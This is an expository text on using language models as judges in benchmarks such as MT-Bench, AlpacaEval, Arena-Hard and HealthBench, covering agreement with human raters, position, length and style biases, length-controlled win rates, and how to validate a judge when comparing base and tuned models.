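MT-Bench has 80 two-turn questions, ten in each of eight categories such as writing, coding and mathematics. In one, the model writes a travel blog post about Hawaii and then rewrites it so that every sentence starts with the letter A. Zheng and colleagues collected about 3,000 votes from 58 people, mostly graduate students, on pairs of answers from six models, and had GPT-4 judge the same pairs.

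Agreement here means the chance that two randomly chosen judges, one of each type, give the same verdict on a random question. The table shows the results for opening turns.

| Verdicts counted | GPT-4 and a person | Two people | Two random judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| All, including ties | 66% | 63% | 33% |
| Decisive only | 85% | 81% | 50% |

The 85% agreement rate, often cited as proof that GPT-4 judges as well as a person, covers only 859 of the 1,343 votes. The rest involved a tie or a verdict that changed with the order of the answers. The comparison with people also favors the judge. If three people vote A, A and B, only one of the three pairs of people agrees, while a judge that votes A agrees with two of the three people. A judge that always sided with the majority would have matched individual people on about 90% of decisive votes, so GPT-4 still fell somewhat short of the best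 possible result.

Agreement rose from about 70% for closely matched models to nearly 100% for very unequal ones. One of the six models was LLaMA-13B, a base model that won at most about 15% of its comparisons in any category. It appeared in 5 of the 15 possible pairs, and these easily judged pairs presumably raised the overall agreement.

### Biases and missed errors

To measure position bias, Zheng and colleagues had GPT-3.5 answer each opening question twice and asked judges to compare the two similar answers in both orders. GPT-4 gave the same verdict both times in 65% of cases, GPT-3.5 in 46% and Claude-v1 in 24%. Most of the contradictory verdicts favoured whichever answer came first. The order hardly mattered when the models differed greatly in quality, and GPT-4's verdicts stayed the same in 98.8% of comparisons between GPT-3.5 and LLaMA-13B. Position bias is therefore a bigger concern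 when a good prompt has brought the base model close to the tuned one in quality.

To test for length bias, the researchers took 23 answers containing a numbered list and padded each list with rephrased copies of its items. Claude-v1 and GPT-3.5 each preferred the padded version in 21 of the 23 cases, and GPT-4 did so in two.

The evidence on self-preference was weaker. GPT-4's win rate was about 10% higher with itself as judge than with human judges, and Claude-v1's was 25% higher, but GPT-3.5 did not favour itself. There was too little data to settle the question. According to *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (2026), later studies found that judges recognise and favour their own output, and linked this to how familiar the text was to them. If familiarity is the cause, a judge tuned as an assistant might favour any tuned model's answer over a base model's, even when the tuned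 model comes from another developer.

Judges can also accept wrong answers to questions they could solve themselves. On a problem about the total price of some books, GPT-4 got the correct $280 when asked directly, but as a judge it endorsed an answer of $295 and copied the faulty sum into its explanation. In a test on ten mathematics questions, GPT-4 judged answers from LLaMA-13B and its tuned version, Vicuna-13B, in both orders. It accepted a wrong answer in 14 of 20 judgements. This fell to 6 when it was prompted to solve the problem first, and to 3 when the prompt included a solution it had written separately.

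### The same tuning on two benchmarks

Zheng and colleagues also tested LLaMA base models and the Vicuna versions they had tuned on ChatGPT conversations that users had shared online. The prompts for MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test, included five solved examples. GPT-4 scored the models' MT-Bench answers from 1 to 10.

| Model | MMLU | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 7B, base | 35.2 | 2.74 |
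| Vicuna 7B, tuned on 3,000 conversations | 37.3 | 5.95 |
| Vicuna 7B, tuned on the full set | 47.1 | 6.00 |
| LLaMA 13B, base | 47.0 | 2.61 |
| Vicuna 13B, tuned on the full set | 52.1 | 6.39 |
| GPT-4 | 86.4 | 8.99 |

MMLU and MT-Bench use different scales, so their gains are easier to compare as shares of the gap between the base model and GPT-4. For the 13-billion-parameter pair, tuning closed 13% of that gap on MMLU and 59% on MT-Bench. For the 7-billion-parameter model tuned on 3,000 conversations, it closed 4% and 51%. Whether tuning appears to help a little or a lot therefore depends on which benchmark an evaluator runs.

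MMLU and MT-Bench measure different things, since only the MMLU prompts contained solved examples. The larger base model scored 12 points higher than the smaller one on MMLU but slightly lower on MT-Bench, so an MT-Bench score below 3 is weak evidence about a base model's knowledge. Later base models scored above 7 on the first turn when researchers gave them URIAL's prompt.

Tuning on the full set raised the smaller model's MMLU score by 12 points, which is surprising because Gudibande and colleagues' imitation models, also tuned on ChatGPT conversations, did not improve on MMLU. Vicuna's larger training set might explain the difference.

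### AlpacaEval and length control

AlpacaEval has 805 instructions, chosen to represent what people typed into a public demo of Alpaca, an early tuned model. For each instruction, the judge gives the probability that the evaluated model's answer is better than the baseline model's. The win rate is the average of these probabilities. *RainbowPO* (2024) describes AlpacaEval as validated against 20,000 human annotations.

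AlpacaEval's baseline was originally text-davinci-003, a tuned OpenAI model from 2022. AlpacaEval 2.0 replaced it with GPT-4 Turbo, so win rates from the two versions are not comparable. The stronger baseline also makes the test less useful for weak models. Alpaca 7B wins only 2.6% of the time against GPT-4 Turbo, which makes it hard to distinguish one base-model prompt from another.

Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, showed that answer length had a large effect on win rates. GPT-4 Turbo's win rate against its own ordinary answers rose from 50% to 64% when they told it to answer in as much detail as possible, and fell to 23% when they told it to be concise.

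Their correction fits a model of the judge's verdicts,

P(evaluated model wins) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(Δθ + φ · tanh(d / s) + Δψ · γ))).

Here Δθ is the difference in strength between the two models, *d* is the length of the evaluated model's answer minus the length of the baseline's, and *s* is the standard deviation of *d*. The fit estimates φ, the effect of length on the verdict. The last term accounts for the instruction's difficulty, γ, which may affect the two models differently. The tanh function keeps the length term between −φ and φ, so each additional paragraph matters less than the one before. To get the corrected win rate, the evaluator sets the length term to zero and averages the predictions over all 805 instructions.

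Suppose Δθ is 0.2, φ is 1 and the instruction term is zero. If the evaluated model's answer is one standard deviation longer than the baseline's, the length term is tanh(1), or 0.76, and the model's predicted chance of winning is 72%. Removing the length term lowers this to 55%, which reflects only the difference in model strength.

On the real leaderboard, the correction lowered the score of a tuned Mistral model, whose answers were 28% longer than the baseline's, from 34.9% to 30.0%. It raised the score of a GPT-4 version, whose answers were 44% shorter, from 15.8% to 30.2%. It also raised the rank correlation with Chatbot Arena from 0.94 to 0.98 over 38 models, though the increase was not quite significant at the usual threshold (p = 0.07).

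Length control can reward bad answers if their length is unusual. Dubois and colleagues cut a GPT-4 model's answers to a few characters, except those that clearly beat the baseline at a similar length. The uncorrected win rate was 3.7%, but length control raised it to 25.9% by attributing the losses to the answers' short length. A safeguard in the final version reduced this to 12.2%. As with Arena's style control, the evaluator should cut a base model's run-on text before applying length control.

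### Style against substance

Controlling for length does not remove the influence of tone or layout. *Style Outweighs Substance* (Feuer, Goldblum and colleagues, 2024) studied this with Arena-Hard-Auto, a benchmark of 500 difficult requests. The researchers asked judges for an overall preference and separate preferences on five qualities. The table shows how strongly each quality's score correlated with the overall score across the models, averaged over four judges.

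| Quality | Correlation with overall score |
|---|---|
| Style | 0.999 |
| Completeness | 0.963 |
| Correctness | 0.881 |
| Safety | 0.727 |
| Conciseness | 0.114 |

These correlations do not prove that style determined the verdicts. The same judge gave all the scores, so it may have scored an answer higher for style because it liked the answer overall, much as Hosking and colleagues' crowdworkers found more factual errors in answers they disliked.

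A second experiment is more convincing because the researchers altered the answers directly. They took the best-scoring model's responses and changed one important fact in each, for example by turning "always" into "never". This lowered the model's score by 13%. Compressing the responses as far as possible lowered it by 63%, and rewriting them in an irritating, sarcastic tone lowered it by 96%. A single wrong fact may be a smaller fault than a hostile tone throughout, and the judge, GPT-4o-mini, is a fairly small model. Still, making every response misleading should have lowered the score more than shortening the responses did.

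This is compatible with Li and colleagues' finding that GPT-4-Turbo penalised severe errors more heavily than voters did. Their analysis covered only errors that the judge had detected, whereas Feuer and colleagues deliberately inserted errors, so judges may well penalise the errors they detect and miss many others.

Researchers also showed in 2024 that a fixed answer with no relevance to the requests could score highly on automatic benchmarks of this kind.

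### Newer judges

Judges have since improved a good deal, especially at recognising correct answers. *JudgeBench* (2024) tests whether a judge can pick the objectively correct answer of two. A GPT-4o judge scored 57%, not far above guessing. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) used a different prompt and measured 67% for GPT-4o and 96% for Claude Opus 4.6.

One study tested 21 judges on three benchmarks, collecting about 541,000 judgements. The judges' rankings changed considerably between benchmarks. Llama 3.3 70B came fifth on MT-Bench, which measures agreement with people's preferences, but 20th on JudgeBench. Length bias was very small for every judge, though the researchers warn that they used only one judging prompt.

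Position bias varied widely across judge models. Gemini 2.5 Pro chose the two positions almost equally often, while Qwen 3 8B chose one of them about 69% of the time. Qwen was also among the most repeatable judges, with a reliability of 0.99 when it judged the same pairs again, so repeating a judgement in the same order cannot reveal position bias.

Norman and colleagues recommend reporting Cohen's kappa, which corrects agreement for chance:

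κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

On MT-Bench, the judges agreed with people on 79 to 85% of the pairs where people had a preference, but kappa was only 0.38 to 0.51. The researchers attribute the gap to chance agreement, but that cannot explain all of it, because if chance agreement is a third, 85% observed agreement gives a kappa of 0.78. The agreement figures exclude ties, while kappa apparently includes them. On the same assumption about chance, GPT-4's 66% agreement in 2023, which included ties, gives a kappa of 0.49, within the range of the newer judges. Much of the gap therefore probably comes from disagreement about which answers are close enough to tie.

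A judge's average score for a model is usually more reliable than its score for a single answer. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) reports correlations between human and machine ratings of 0.14 to 0.60 for individual responses, depending on the trait, and much better agreement on averages for whole models. Agreement also depends on the task. *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.58 for image generation but only 0.16 for inventing acronyms. Averaging cancels random errors, but it cannot remove a bias that affects all of one model's answers, such as a tendency to give lower scores to text that doesn't sound like an assistant.

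### Rubrics written by experts

Giving GPT-4 a reference answer greatly reduced its errors in grading mathematics. A rubric helps in a similar way with open-ended requests, because experts decide in advance what a good answer should contain and the judge only checks whether the response contains it.

The best-known example is HealthBench, which OpenAI released in 2025. *Medmarks* (2026) describes it as having 5,000 conversations about health and 48,562 criteria, written by 262 physicians from 60 countries. Each conversation has its own rubric. There are also 34 consensus criteria, which apply to 3,671 of the conversations. Several physicians validated these for critical behaviour such as referring an emergency.

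GPT-4.1 applies the rubrics. The Decoder's *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark* reports that OpenAI compared the model's judgements with those of physicians and found about as much agreement as between different physicians. This is a reasonable standard, but as with MT-Bench, a judge can meet it without usually being right. GPT-4.1 was also one of the models OpenAI reported as outperforming physicians on the test, so it was grading its own answers. A second judge from another developer would have been a useful check.

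Scoring answers against a rubric works better than asking which answer is better when comparing a base model with its tuned version, because the base model can meet a criterion about content without sounding like an assistant. Rubrics may still favour long answers, which have more chances to mention the points experts listed in the rubric.

### Predicting votes with AutoEval

In 2026, Arena introduced AutoEval to rank new models before enough people have voted on them. It uses a reward model trained on millions of Arena's votes. According to Arena's *AutoEval scores*, the program samples real prompts and answers from the site, has the new model answer the same prompts, and computes the new model's probability of winning from the difference between the two answers' reward scores. It then combines these predicted votes with people's votes on other models. A ranking takes less than an hour,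 and Arena updates the score once enough people have voted.

To test AutoEval, Arena trained a reward model on data up to the end of April 2026 and used it to score the models released afterwards. Its scores had a rank correlation above 0.98 with scores from human votes. This is a good test because the scored models were new, but Arena ran it on its own product.

The correlation is also less precise than it sounds, since swapping first with second, third with fourth and so on through a list of 40 models still leaves a rank correlation above 0.99. LMSYS (2024), the group that started Chatbot Arena, warned that rank correlation can be unreliable because it ignores the uncertainty in each position. Arena's results for individual pairs are more informative. AutoEval picked the better model more than 90% of the time when the scores were over 10 points apart. People's votes cannot separate models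 within 5 points of each other either.

A reward model that predicts votes perfectly also reproduces the voters' mistakes. In Li and colleagues' analysis, Chatbot Arena's voters hardly cared about moderate errors, so such a model would give those errors just as little weight. A developer who used it to choose between versions of a model would repeat that mistake thousands of times, with no human votes to check against. Evaluators should therefore test for correctness separately. Frick, Li and colleagues provide data for testing both agreement with human preferences and correctness in *A New Benchmark for Evaluating Reward Models and LLM Judges*, which includes 16,038 human preferences and 81,760 answers whose correctness a program can verify.

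### Testing a judge on base-model outputs

Developers built most of these judges to compare assistants, and a base model's answer can lose for reasons that have little to do with its content. In an example from Zheng and colleagues, LLaMA-13B and Vicuna-13B had both learned that the money supply increases when the US central bank buys bonds. When asked for three effects on daily life, LLaMA mostly repeated the point about the money supply, while Vicuna wrote organised paragraphs on interest rates, inflation and employment. GPT-4 preferred Vicuna's answer, which seems right. But it also called the answer accurate, although Vicuna had written that the purchases might push mortgage rates up, when they normally push them down.

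Run-on text can also cause judging errors. If a base model gives good advice about houseplants and then makes up a new user question, the judge may mark the whole answer as irrelevant or misidentify who wrote what. AutoEval's reward model was presumably trained on few such outputs, since Arena compares tuned models.

Agreement figures from other studies cannot show how much these problems matter for the pair being compared, so the evaluator needs human labels for that pair. The evaluator could follow *Redirected, Not Removed* (2026), which had two people label 150 responses, balanced across tasks and models, and compared their agreement with each other to their agreement with the judge. For a matched pair, about 200 comparisons would be a sensible start, with the base model's answers shown to the labellers exactly as the judge will see them. The results might look like this (the numbers are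 invented).

| People's verdict | Judge prefers tuned | Judge calls a tie | Judge prefers base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tuned model better (130) | 124 | 4 | 2 |
| Tie (20) | 14 | 4 | 2 |
| Base model better (50) | 25 | 5 | 20 |

When the judge and people both pick a winner, they agree 84% of the time, almost the same as GPT-4's agreement rate with people on MT-Bench. But the judge fails to pick the base model in most of the cases where people preferred it. With ties counted as half a win, the tuned model's win rate is 70% according to people and 85% according to the judge. The agreement rate alone would not reveal this 15-point error.

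Evaluators can also use the sample to correct the judge's win rate on a larger set. If the judge gives the tuned model a win rate of 86% on 2,000 further prompts of the same kind, subtracting the 15-point error leaves about 71%. The 95% interval is about ±5.5 points, compared with ±6 from the 200 human verdicts alone. A judge this biased adds almost no precision, and the money would be better spent on more raters.

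To find the cause of the error, the evaluator can edit some of the base model's answers and run the judge again. One version cuts the run-on text, and another adds an assistant's usual greeting and layout, with the content unchanged. If these edits change many of the judge's verdicts but few of the raters', form affects the judge's verdicts more than it affects people's. The evaluator needs a new labelled sample after changing the base model's prompt or stop rule, because either change can make its answers look more or less like an assistant's.
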